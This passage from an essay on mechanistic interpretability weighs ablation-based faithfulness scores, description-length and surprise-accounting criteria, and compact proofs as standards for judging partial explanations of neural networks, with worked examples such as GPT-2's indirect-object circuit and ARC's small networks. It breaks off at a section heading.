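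The circuit's score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's logit difference. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

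A defender of the view can reply that different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known in advance. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys information that the network needs, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong. Both results are correct, because the first shows what the network needs to do the task at all, and the second shows what it needs to treat one input differently from another.

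Craver and Kaplan's point about contrasts applies to ablation. The replacement value determines which alternative outcome the actual one is compared with, and which details are relevant depends on that alternative. Someone explaining why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "the" should therefore use a different ablation from someone explaining why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

This is a good answer when the choice of ablation reflects a choice of question. It doesn't help with the order of averaging, or with Miller and colleagues' finding that the score rises with the number of sentences used to compute the average activity, because nobody has a question whose answer depends on these details.

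*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that scores still depended on the replacement values. The original 26 heads scored 96% with average activity, 64% with activity from other sentences, and 91% with values tuned to make the circuit imitate the model. Circuits found by one automated method scored 149%, 100% and 97% on the same three tests, so no one test is always the harshest.

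*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another source of inflation. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method never selected. But in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits from a fast discovery method recovered less than 30% even on the data used to find them, and four of these scored zero or below.

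Different tests can rank the same explanations differently. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits even when the same method found both and they are the same size. How often and how badly the scores misranked circuits depended on the kind of ablation used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several kinds of ablation instead of choosing one. This seems sensible, since a circuit that passes under only one kind probably did so because of a quirk of that test.

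### Several circuits can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Unlike a language model, this network is small enough for researchers to test every candidate circuit.

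Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that reproduced a neural network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they could assign logical steps to the neurons in several ways that fitted the neurons' activity. They also started with two algorithms and looked for each inside the network. They found each one in several places, with perfect scores on a test that changes the network's internal states and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

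Algorithms that produce the same behaviour can differ in substance. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. These methods always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps, so it is odd to say that each is *the* way the network gets its answer.

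Sometimes two different explanations both reproduce a behaviour because the network contains two circuits that each produce it. Both circuits then belong in the explanation, and it is a mistake to stop after finding one. The completeness test is meant to catch this mistake, but it helps less when two explanations assign different functions to the same neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the demand for a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation let us predict or control the network. Someone who holds that reproduction is sufficient should probably accept this. If two accounts agree on every input and every intervention, it is hard to see what further fact could make one of them wrong.

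In practice, however, researchers never test every input and intervention. Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every long string of brackets in a dataset also began with an opening bracket, the account "this head measures length" would do as well as "this head checks the first bracket". The two accounts would make different predictions for a long string that began with a closing bracket. Non-uniqueness is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because when several explanations pass, some may fail on inputs that nobody has tried.

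### High averages and rare failures

The indirect-object circuit matches the model on average, but not on each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of sentences could span up to 50 percentage points, and that a few extreme sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The average can look good because scores that are much too high cancel out scores that are much too low.

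Zhang and colleagues looked at the sentences that the model gets wrong, which are under 1% of the total. When they replaced the other heads' activity with average activity, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, overall agreement was still almost 99%. On the remaining 84.8% of errors, the circuit gave the right answer, so it is a poor explanation of how GPT-2 fails at this task, despite being a good one of how it succeeds.

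The rarity of errors in the examples used to find a circuit does not fully explain why the circuit reproduces errors less well than right answers. In one test by Zhang and colleagues with multiple-choice science questions, the model was wrong on 38% of those examples, yet a circuit that kept 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close right answers, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, but those for the indirect-object circuits remained.

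Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing errors by adding parts of the model back to the circuit. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, GPT-2 made 225 errors, of which the original circuit reproduced 32. With 63 head-and-position pairs added, the circuit reproduced 169, and its agreement with GPT-2 on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points. They also traced how some individual errors arose. In one sentence, heads outside the original circuit affect what the name-copying heads attend to, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

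This result can be read as a defence of the view. Nobody had required the original circuit to reproduce errors, and when Zhang and colleagues did, the test showed that something was missing and helped them find it. The 26 heads reproduce the phenomenon if it is "GPT-2 usually prefers the right name", but not if it is "GPT-2 gives these particular answers". One can then require agreement on each kind of input separately, or on the worst input rather than the average one.

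But this only works for kinds of input that somebody has thought of and can collect. Zhang and colleagues could list the model's errors because they knew the right answers. If an omitted part of a network is active on only one input in a billion, replacing it will almost certainly leave the measured behaviour unchanged, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

Leaving something out can also make an explanation look better. The heads that push against the right answer lower the model's score on ordinary sentences, so a circuit that omits them can recover more of that score than it should. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can miss such omissions, and proposes letting an adversary add detail wherever it would most change the explanation's score.

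### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Two programs can give the same answers by different methods. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one at a time and another might calculate 100 × 101/2. Both output 5,050, but a description of the second program would be a bad explanation of the first.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness, a distinction it credits to Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). An explanation has behavioural faithfulness to the extent that its outputs match the network's. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations on the inputs in question.

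An explanation can score highly on behavioural faithfulness and still miss part of what makes a model's outputs accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a simple linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the formula 0.67, while a linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. The 8% of variation in the network's predictions that the first formula missed therefore included what made the network more accurate than a linear formula.

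The example of Eshbaugh's formula shows that the missing 8% can contain what one wanted to explain. Whether 92% is enough depends on whether one wants to explain the network's predictions in general or its advantage over simpler methods. The example does not show that a close match can come from the wrong steps, because the formula was never meant to describe the network's internal steps.

Circuit tests fall between the two kinds of faithfulness. A circuit consists of the network's own heads and connections, so it can't reach the answer by a method entirely different from the network's. But a list of heads can recover 100% of the behaviour with no account of what the heads do, and most of us would say that such a list shows where to look for an explanation without providing one. Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing explanatory faithfulness because it checks the claimed steps, though only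 for which inputs the network treats alike at each step. The view that reproduction is sufficient is much more plausible if it means reproducing the steps as well as the outputs.

### What is missing in large models

Many neurons and attention heads in large language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often build explanations from "features" instead. To find these, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code. The sum never exactly equals the original activations, and any explanation in terms of features leaves out the difference, which is called the reconstruction error.

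In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

The reconstruction error is also more systematic than random noise. Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with their reconstructions disturbed a model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving them the same distance in a random direction. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found that a linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of its size. Larger dictionaries also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Noise could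 perhaps be ignored, but this regularity suggests that the errors contain computation that nobody has yet described.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, reproduce a model's behaviour partly with components they don't explain. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built out of features, and draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the substitute chose the same next word as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which make up the difference between the substitute and the real layers. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model instead of explaining them.

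With these additions the graph necessarily reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, because the error terms consist of whatever was missing. The error terms are a numerical version of Craver's filler terms. A score of 100% obtained this way is not evidence that the explanation is good, and Anthropic's researchers do not claim that it is. They reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

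One way to avoid reconstruction error is to build circuits from neurons, whose activations are the network's own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that these circuits can be small too. But the neurons outside the circuit still do something, and the researchers replace their activity with averages to score the circuit. The unexplained part then appears as the gap between the circuit's score and 100% instead of as an error term. Gauderis and colleagues likewise allow for interpretations that leave some components of a model unexplained, since in practice all interpretations do.

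### The verdict on the 432-parameter network

If we compare only accuracy, ARC's hand-built network more than fully explains the trained one. The hand-built network is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network and 10% expected from guessing. It therefore recovers (99 − 10)/(95.3 − 10) = 104% of the trained network's performance above chance.

The hand-built network does much worse if we compare individual answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-2. It makes so few errors that it can reproduce at most about a fifth of the trained network's errors. We don't know how faithfully it explains the trained network, because most of its neurons have no established counterpart there.

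The five neurons that ARC described are at least parts of the right network. One could test them as a circuit by keeping them, replacing the activity of the other 11 and measuring the network's accuracy. Keane damaged the network by ablating single neurons, so it probably would not work without 11 of them. If the phenomenon to be explained is only that the sum of neurons 2 and 4 follows the running maximum, those two neurons should pass such a test easily, because the other neurons hardly affect them.

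The whole network is the only circuit that anyone has shown to be sufficient to reproduce the 95.3% accuracy, including the mistakes. It recovers exactly 100% of the performance under every kind of ablation, because there is nothing left to ablate, and its outputs are the same as the original network's on every input, including rare ones. If reproducing the behaviour is the only criterion, we have no reason to prefer a good account of five neurons to a printout of all 432 parameters.

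## The view that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains

If explanation is compression, a printout of a network's weights doesn't qualify, because it is no shorter than what it is supposed to explain. A list of every possible input with its output predicts the network's behavior perfectly, but fails for the same reason. On this view, understanding something means finding regularities in it, and each regularity allows a shorter description. Kepler's ellipses, for example, replaced long tables of planetary positions with a handful of numbers. We can therefore measure how much someone has understood by how much they can shorten the description.

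### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because each answer halves the list and ten halvings leave one item.

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to state what it gets wrong. Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,024 questions. Listing its answers takes 1,024 bits. If a rule takes 50 bits to state and fails on eight questions, identifying each exception takes another 10 bits, so the total is 130 bits.

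According to the minimum description length principle, we should choose the explanation with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and the list of its exceptions. This determines how much an explanation may omit. If three exceptions take 30 bits to list, an amendment that removes them is worth making if it adds 20 bits to the explanation, but not if it adds 40.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a related score for mechanisms. The score is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. An explanation is surprising to the extent that it relies on coincidences. Relying on a weight being positive, when it could just as easily have been negative, adds one bit. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits.

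The two scores can differ. The shortest description of what a device does may be "it always outputs TRUE", however complicated the device is. Surprise accounting takes the device as given and measures how well we can explain why it always outputs TRUE.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with two halves. Each half is a tree of seven gates that takes the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two outputs. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and some of the wires into the gates carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

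Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have gone either way, so the surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR. An OR outputs FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE now carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Stating that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit.

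The next pattern is in the NOTs. In the first layer, a wire in one half has a NOT exactly when the matching wire in the other half lacks one. In all later layers, matching wires either both have a NOT or both lack one. There are 15 pairs of matching wires, so this pattern takes 15 bits to describe. It makes matching signals in the two halves tend to disagree, but if we treat the choice of AND or OR as random, this tendency halves with each layer. The correlation is only −0.125 by the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.1%.

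Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not both" means the same as "at least one is not", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
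| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is a problem for using the score to measure progress. The pattern of NOTs is most of the full explanation, but finding it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. So an explanation that is one step from complete can be nearly worthless by this measure.

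### The network with ten parameters

ARC did the same calculations for a trained 10-parameter network related to the 432-parameter one. This network takes only two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong.

The network's answer depends only on the difference between the scores it gives the two positions. Lines from the origin divide the plane of input pairs (x, y) into six regions. Within each region, the second position's score minus the first's equals ax − by, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the region. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever x is larger and negative whenever y is larger.

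ARC's explanation relies on 40 bits of coincidence:

- **14 bits for signs and sizes.** ARC checked whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size. The layout of the six regions follows from this.
- **4 bits for comparisons.** In four of the regions, the network is right as long as a particular one of a and b is the larger.
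- **22 bits for a near-equality.** The other two regions contain the line x = y, where the network has to separate numbers that may be very close, so a and b must be almost the same. They agree to about 1 part in 2,048, which costs 11 bits per region.

Almost no surprise is left over, because the explanation also predicts how often the network fails. The small mismatch between a and b tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from x = y. The network fails on inputs between the two lines, which make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000.

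### When nothing is left to explain

Forty bits is a low score, but that alone doesn't show that no better explanation exists, so ARC compares the score with the amount of optimisation used to select the network. Suppose only one in a trillion randomly chosen networks (about one in 2⁴⁰) would do the task this well. Training then had to provide about 40 bits of optimisation, and we should expect to find 40 bits of coincidence in the result. If an explanation relies on many more, some of the coincidences it treats as separate probably have a common cause. ARC therefore says that we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

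The logic circuit meets this criterion exactly. ARC chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation. This involved 23 yes-or-no choices, and the explanation is 23 bits long.

For the trained network, ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. The size of the weights sets only a loose upper limit. Ten weights stored at 32 bits each take up 320 bits, so an explanation eight times as long as the 40-bit one would still be within the limit.

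ARC also warns that checking regions one by one would not count as full understanding of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. For its 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and it is less sure that the result counts as full understanding.

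By this criterion, a list can fully explain why a network gets memorised facts right. Suppose a network has learned 1,000 yes-or-no labels that someone assigned by tossing a coin. Training had to supply 1,000 bits of selection for the network to get them all right, and a table of the labels also takes 1,000 bits, so the table fully explains why the network gets them right. The table is inadequate only if a shorter account exists, as it does when the labels follow a rule that the network has learned.

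### A hidden layer that adds up rectangles

Most attempts at compression concern networks too large for anyone to count every coincidence. One of the most successful concerns a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves the network's hidden layer. To confirm what the layer did in between, they had to run it on every pair of numbers, so they had not compressed that part of the explanation.

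Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the layer works. The network represents each number as an angle and averages its two inputs, which gives half the angle of their sum. The 512 hidden neurons then have to double it. Each neuron has its own phase φ, the angle by which its input is shifted, and its output is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' outputs is like adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. The total approximates an integral over the whole circle:

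∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. This one-line formula replaces a layer of 512 neurons. Its right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The rectangles miss the true integral by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues measured compression by how much work it takes to verify the explanation on every input. From the weights alone, they could guarantee only that the error was below a bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the difference to partial cancellation between the errors where rectangles overlap and the errors where they leave gaps. They do not understand this cancellation, and nobody knows how to calculate it without much computation.

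The formula also left out a weaker signal that the network uses. In the formula, the main signal is multiplied by a factor that shrinks almost to zero when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. But the network's scores fitted a formula without this factor better (R² of 0.98, against 0.86 with it), so something had to be making up for the lost signal. Yip and colleagues found the weaker signal in a part of the neurons' activity that would have been easy to discard. A single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' input, but the remainder includes a signal at twice that frequency, which supports the right answer where the main signal fades.

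Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had the same match between input and output frequencies in every neuron. The integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies those 100 networks used.

### Compressing activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries of features. They imagined sending the activations to a friend, who would need the dictionary once and then, for each word fragment, a list of the active features and their strengths.

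In one autoencoder for GPT-2, about 65 of 25,000 features are active at a time. Identifying a feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so describing the activations by their features takes about 1,405 bits per fragment of text. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

One could shorten the list of features by giving every possible text of 128 fragments its own entry in the dictionary, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this code would take 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a slip, because they multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 but fewer than sending the raw activations would take. The decisive objection to such a code is that its dictionary would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

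The 1,405 bits are also only part of the full description length, because the autoencoder captures 93% of the variance in the activations and the total omits the bits needed to correct the rest.

Ayonrinde and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using autoencoders that all had the same error on images of handwritten digits. Those with small dictionaries built each digit from many tiny fragments. Those with the largest dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder with a dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging, since a person would probably also describe a digit by its strokes.

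Description length can also correct a bias in the usual practice of minimising the number of active features. Suppose two features are each present 10% of the time, independently. Adding a third feature for "both at once" always reduces the average number of active features, in this case from 0.20 to 0.19. But it increases the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits, so the extra feature is not justified. If the two nearly always occur together, with both present 9% of the time and each alone 1% of the time, the extra feature shortens the description to 0.60 bits.

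### Compressing weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to compress the weights instead of the activations. They looked for simple components that add up to the original weights, with the network needing only a few of them for any given input. One of their test networks computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron description could not separate the functions. Their method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

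The early method was hard to use on anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable version, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 working parts, each of which reads one pattern in the activations and writes another. On average, the model needs 205 of these parts, or about 2%, at each position in a text. With only those parts running, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had first reached after about 12% of its training.

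Bushnaq and colleagues show why using few parts is not enough. Someone could invent a separate part for each text in the dataset that gives the right output on that text, then add one last part to make the sum equal the original weights. Each text would use only one part and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the result would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model. They therefore require that the parts a text does not need can be switched off in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The invented parts fail this test because they interfere with one another.

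The real decomposition only partly passes the test. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts to switch off. Switching off the combination found after 20 steps of searching changed the model's predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83), while the one found after 320 steps changed them drastically (40.2). They suggest that this may be acceptable if nobody is likely to switch off such a combination in practice. In that case, a description that omits the nearly inactive parts is mostly faithful and much shorter, and they think the shorter length is usually worth the loss of faithfulness.

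They also acknowledge that their method shortens the description of the weights used on each input only as a stand-in for the goal, a short description of the computation those weights perform. They have no general measure of how simple a part is.

### The choice of language

The length of an explanation in bits depends on the language in which it is written. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only because ARC assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, the eight observations about gates would need two bits each, and the best explanation would be 31 bits long instead of 23. In a language with a single word for "a circuit whose halves negate each other", it might take almost no bits.

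The standard mathematical reply is that for any two languages that can express every computation, a program of fixed length can translate between them, so description lengths in the two never differ by more than the length of that program. This is reassuring for a description of a billion bits, but it does not help much with a 40-bit explanation, because the translator could easily be longer than the explanation.

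A more modest reply, which works better for small cases, is that people can still compare explanations of the same thing if they agree on the language beforehand. For the logic circuit, allowing four kinds of gate alters the totals but not their order, and the full explanation still has the lowest total by 77 bits. The absolute numbers are much less reliable, which matters for ARC's criterion of full understanding because it compares two absolute numbers.

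### Short explanations that are false

A short explanation can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model, each in an account much shorter than the model's weights.

Defenders of compression can answer that description length includes the bits needed to correct errors, so a false account becomes longer. But this counts only errors about whatever is being described. If only the network's outputs are described, an account can be wrong about the internal steps without becoming longer, as long as the outputs match. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues require their parts to add up to the network's actual weights, and why ARC counts coincidences in the network itself.

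Rare behaviour is a harder problem for this view. Suppose a mechanism changes a network's answer on one input in a billion and takes 1,000 bits to describe. In a record of a billion inputs, identifying the one exception takes about 30 bits. The shortest description therefore lists the exception and leaves out the mechanism, even if that one answer matters more than all the others.

### What a person can grasp

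Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey accept that a short explanation may be as unreadable as a compressed computer file, so they add a requirement they call independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each feature separately, and understanding all of them must require nothing beyond understanding each one. Otherwise, they might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features in a 25,000-feature dictionary.

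Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, provide evidence that two decompositions of a model's weights can be similarly economical but differ greatly in how readable their parts are. They split one weight matrix from the language model Gemma-2-2B using Bushnaq and colleagues' method and then their own, which ties each part to a feature in the activations. Both used 36,864 parts, with 32 active on average. Another language model then tried to pick, from five texts, the only one that did not activate a given part. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% of the time with the older one, which is no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues point out that one matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone do not determine which corresponds to what the model does.

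One could also deny that an explanation needs a human reader. ARC wants explanations from which a computer can derive facts about a network, and it calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". This position is coherent, but it changes what it means to understand a network, since a network might then count as understood even if no person understands it.

### What simplicity trades against

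Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several virtues of an explanation, which they collect from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They distinguish three meanings of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation can become simpler in one sense and less simple in another, as when the extra feature reduced the number of active features but increased the number of bits.

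Brevity most obviously trades off against accuracy, and description length quantifies that trade-off. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to succeed on new data and to unify different phenomena. They rate circuits well for accuracy but poorly for unification, because researchers usually find a circuit for one behaviour at a time. Compression could encourage unification if researchers applied it across several behaviours at once. If ten behaviours all depend on a mechanism that takes 200 bits to describe, ten separate explanations use 2,000 bits to describe it, while a joint explanation uses 200.

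They also list being hard to vary as a virtue, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. Measured in bits, this quantity is the negative of description length, so no small change to a hard-to-vary explanation can reduce the total description length.

The logic circuit shows that this condition is weak. "The final gate is an OR" is hard to vary, because adding any one observation about a pair of wires or gates adds a bit of length and saves nothing. But this explanation is still 84 bits worse than the best one. Someone who accepted only changes that immediately improved the score would stop there and never discover that the two halves are opposites.

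### The verdict on the 432-parameter network

All 432 weights, printed at 32 bits each, take up 13,824 bits. On this view, an explanation would have to be shorter than that and still yield the 95.3%.

ARC's work on five hidden neurons achieves some compression. Each neuron has 17 incoming weights, and ARC replaced all 85 with a few ones, minus ones and zeros, which introduced a small, unmeasured error. But nobody has derived an estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy from this, so it has not yet made that figure less surprising. It may be like the pattern of NOTs, which was almost useless until someone found the rest.

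If we want to compress only the trained network's answers, the hand-built network does well at first. Listing one answer out of ten takes 3.3 bits. If the two networks disagree on only 3.7% of inputs, the lowest rate possible, correcting the hand-built network's answers takes about 0.35 bits per input, a saving of almost 90%, even if the trained network's mistakes look random. However, the corrections accumulate, and after about 40,000 inputs they take up more bits than the printout, which never needs correcting. With enough data, by this standard the printout is again the better description of the answers, unless someone finds a shorter account of the weights.

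## The view that the unexplained part must be bounded by proof

Description length penalises an omission for how often it causes errors, not for how much harm the errors do. Someone who cares about the harm might accept a gap only if they know the most harm it could cause. Suppose an auditor finds that a company that reported a profit of £50,000 left some bills out of its accounts. If the missing bills can't exceed £1,000, the auditor knows the true profit is at least £49,000, even without knowing what the bills were for. On this view, a partial explanation of a neural network is acceptable if somebody can prove a similar limit for the part it leaves out.

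One can think of such a proof as a worst-case ablation. An ordinary ablation tests one replacement value at a time, while this one sets the unexplained part, on every input, to whatever value lowers the score most. If the network still scores well, nothing the unexplained part does could ruin its performance. This is close to what Strevens's procedure requires. Nobody can try every possible value, so the worst case has to come from a mathematical argument.

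Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. Their theorems have the form:

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

Here t is an input, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the network's output and f is a score. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem is that the network's accuracy is at least b.

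Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from a network's weights, together with a general argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on a particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much computation the program does.

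It is possible to prove a bound on a network's accuracy without understanding how the network works. Its accuracy is at least 0%, which can be proved without looking at it, and running it on every input gives the exact figure, given enough time. Running it on half of the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation is useful here only if it gives a better bound than these methods for the same amount of computation, in which case the result is called a compact proof.

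### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network started from different random weights. Each has a single attention head, no layers of ordinary neurons and 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of sequences.

The head gives each of the four numbers a score, turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%, and averages what the numbers contribute, weighted by those shares. Gross and colleagues found that a number's score hardly depends on its position or on which number comes last, but rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. Shares grow exponentially with scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. Attention to a number raises the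 network's output for that number. On the sequence 10, 60, 58, 3, about 92% of the attention goes to 60, and the network outputs 60.

The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but a number that small is the largest of the four in only one sequence in 7,000. A direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, contributes very little.

Each piece of this account reduces the number of cases the proof has to check. Without the account, a brute-force proof has to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences.

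The next proof relies on the head taking a weighted average. Consider the sequence 5, 60, 20, 12, where 60 is the largest number and 12 is the last. Gross and colleagues proved, roughly, that if the network is right when the other two places both hold 5 (60, 5, 5, 12) and when they both hold 20 (60, 20, 20, 12), it is also right when one holds 5 and the other holds 20. The program therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic. It takes about four million times less computation than brute force and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

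A "sub-cubic" proof also uses the steep rise in attention. If the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that it hardly matters which numbers they are. The program can replace them all with whichever would do the most harm, instead of checking them one by one. This cuts the computation by another factor of 16, but the bound falls to 70.2%.

Much of the loss in such proofs comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is anywhere between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of only 34.9%.

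The 102 proof strategies tested were the brute-force proof, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The variants that need the least computation avoid multiplying the network's matrices together wherever possible.

| Proof | Understanding it uses | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The head averages; order hardly matters | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
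| Sub-cubic | Also, much smaller numbers get little attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Most economical | Also, attention depends almost entirely on size | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last proof would be noticeably shorter than the third for larger networks, but at this size both take about 2²¹ operations. Gross and colleagues also found no way to handle the copying step with little computation, and they attribute this to not understanding how the weights carry it out.

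### How much a proof leaves unexplained

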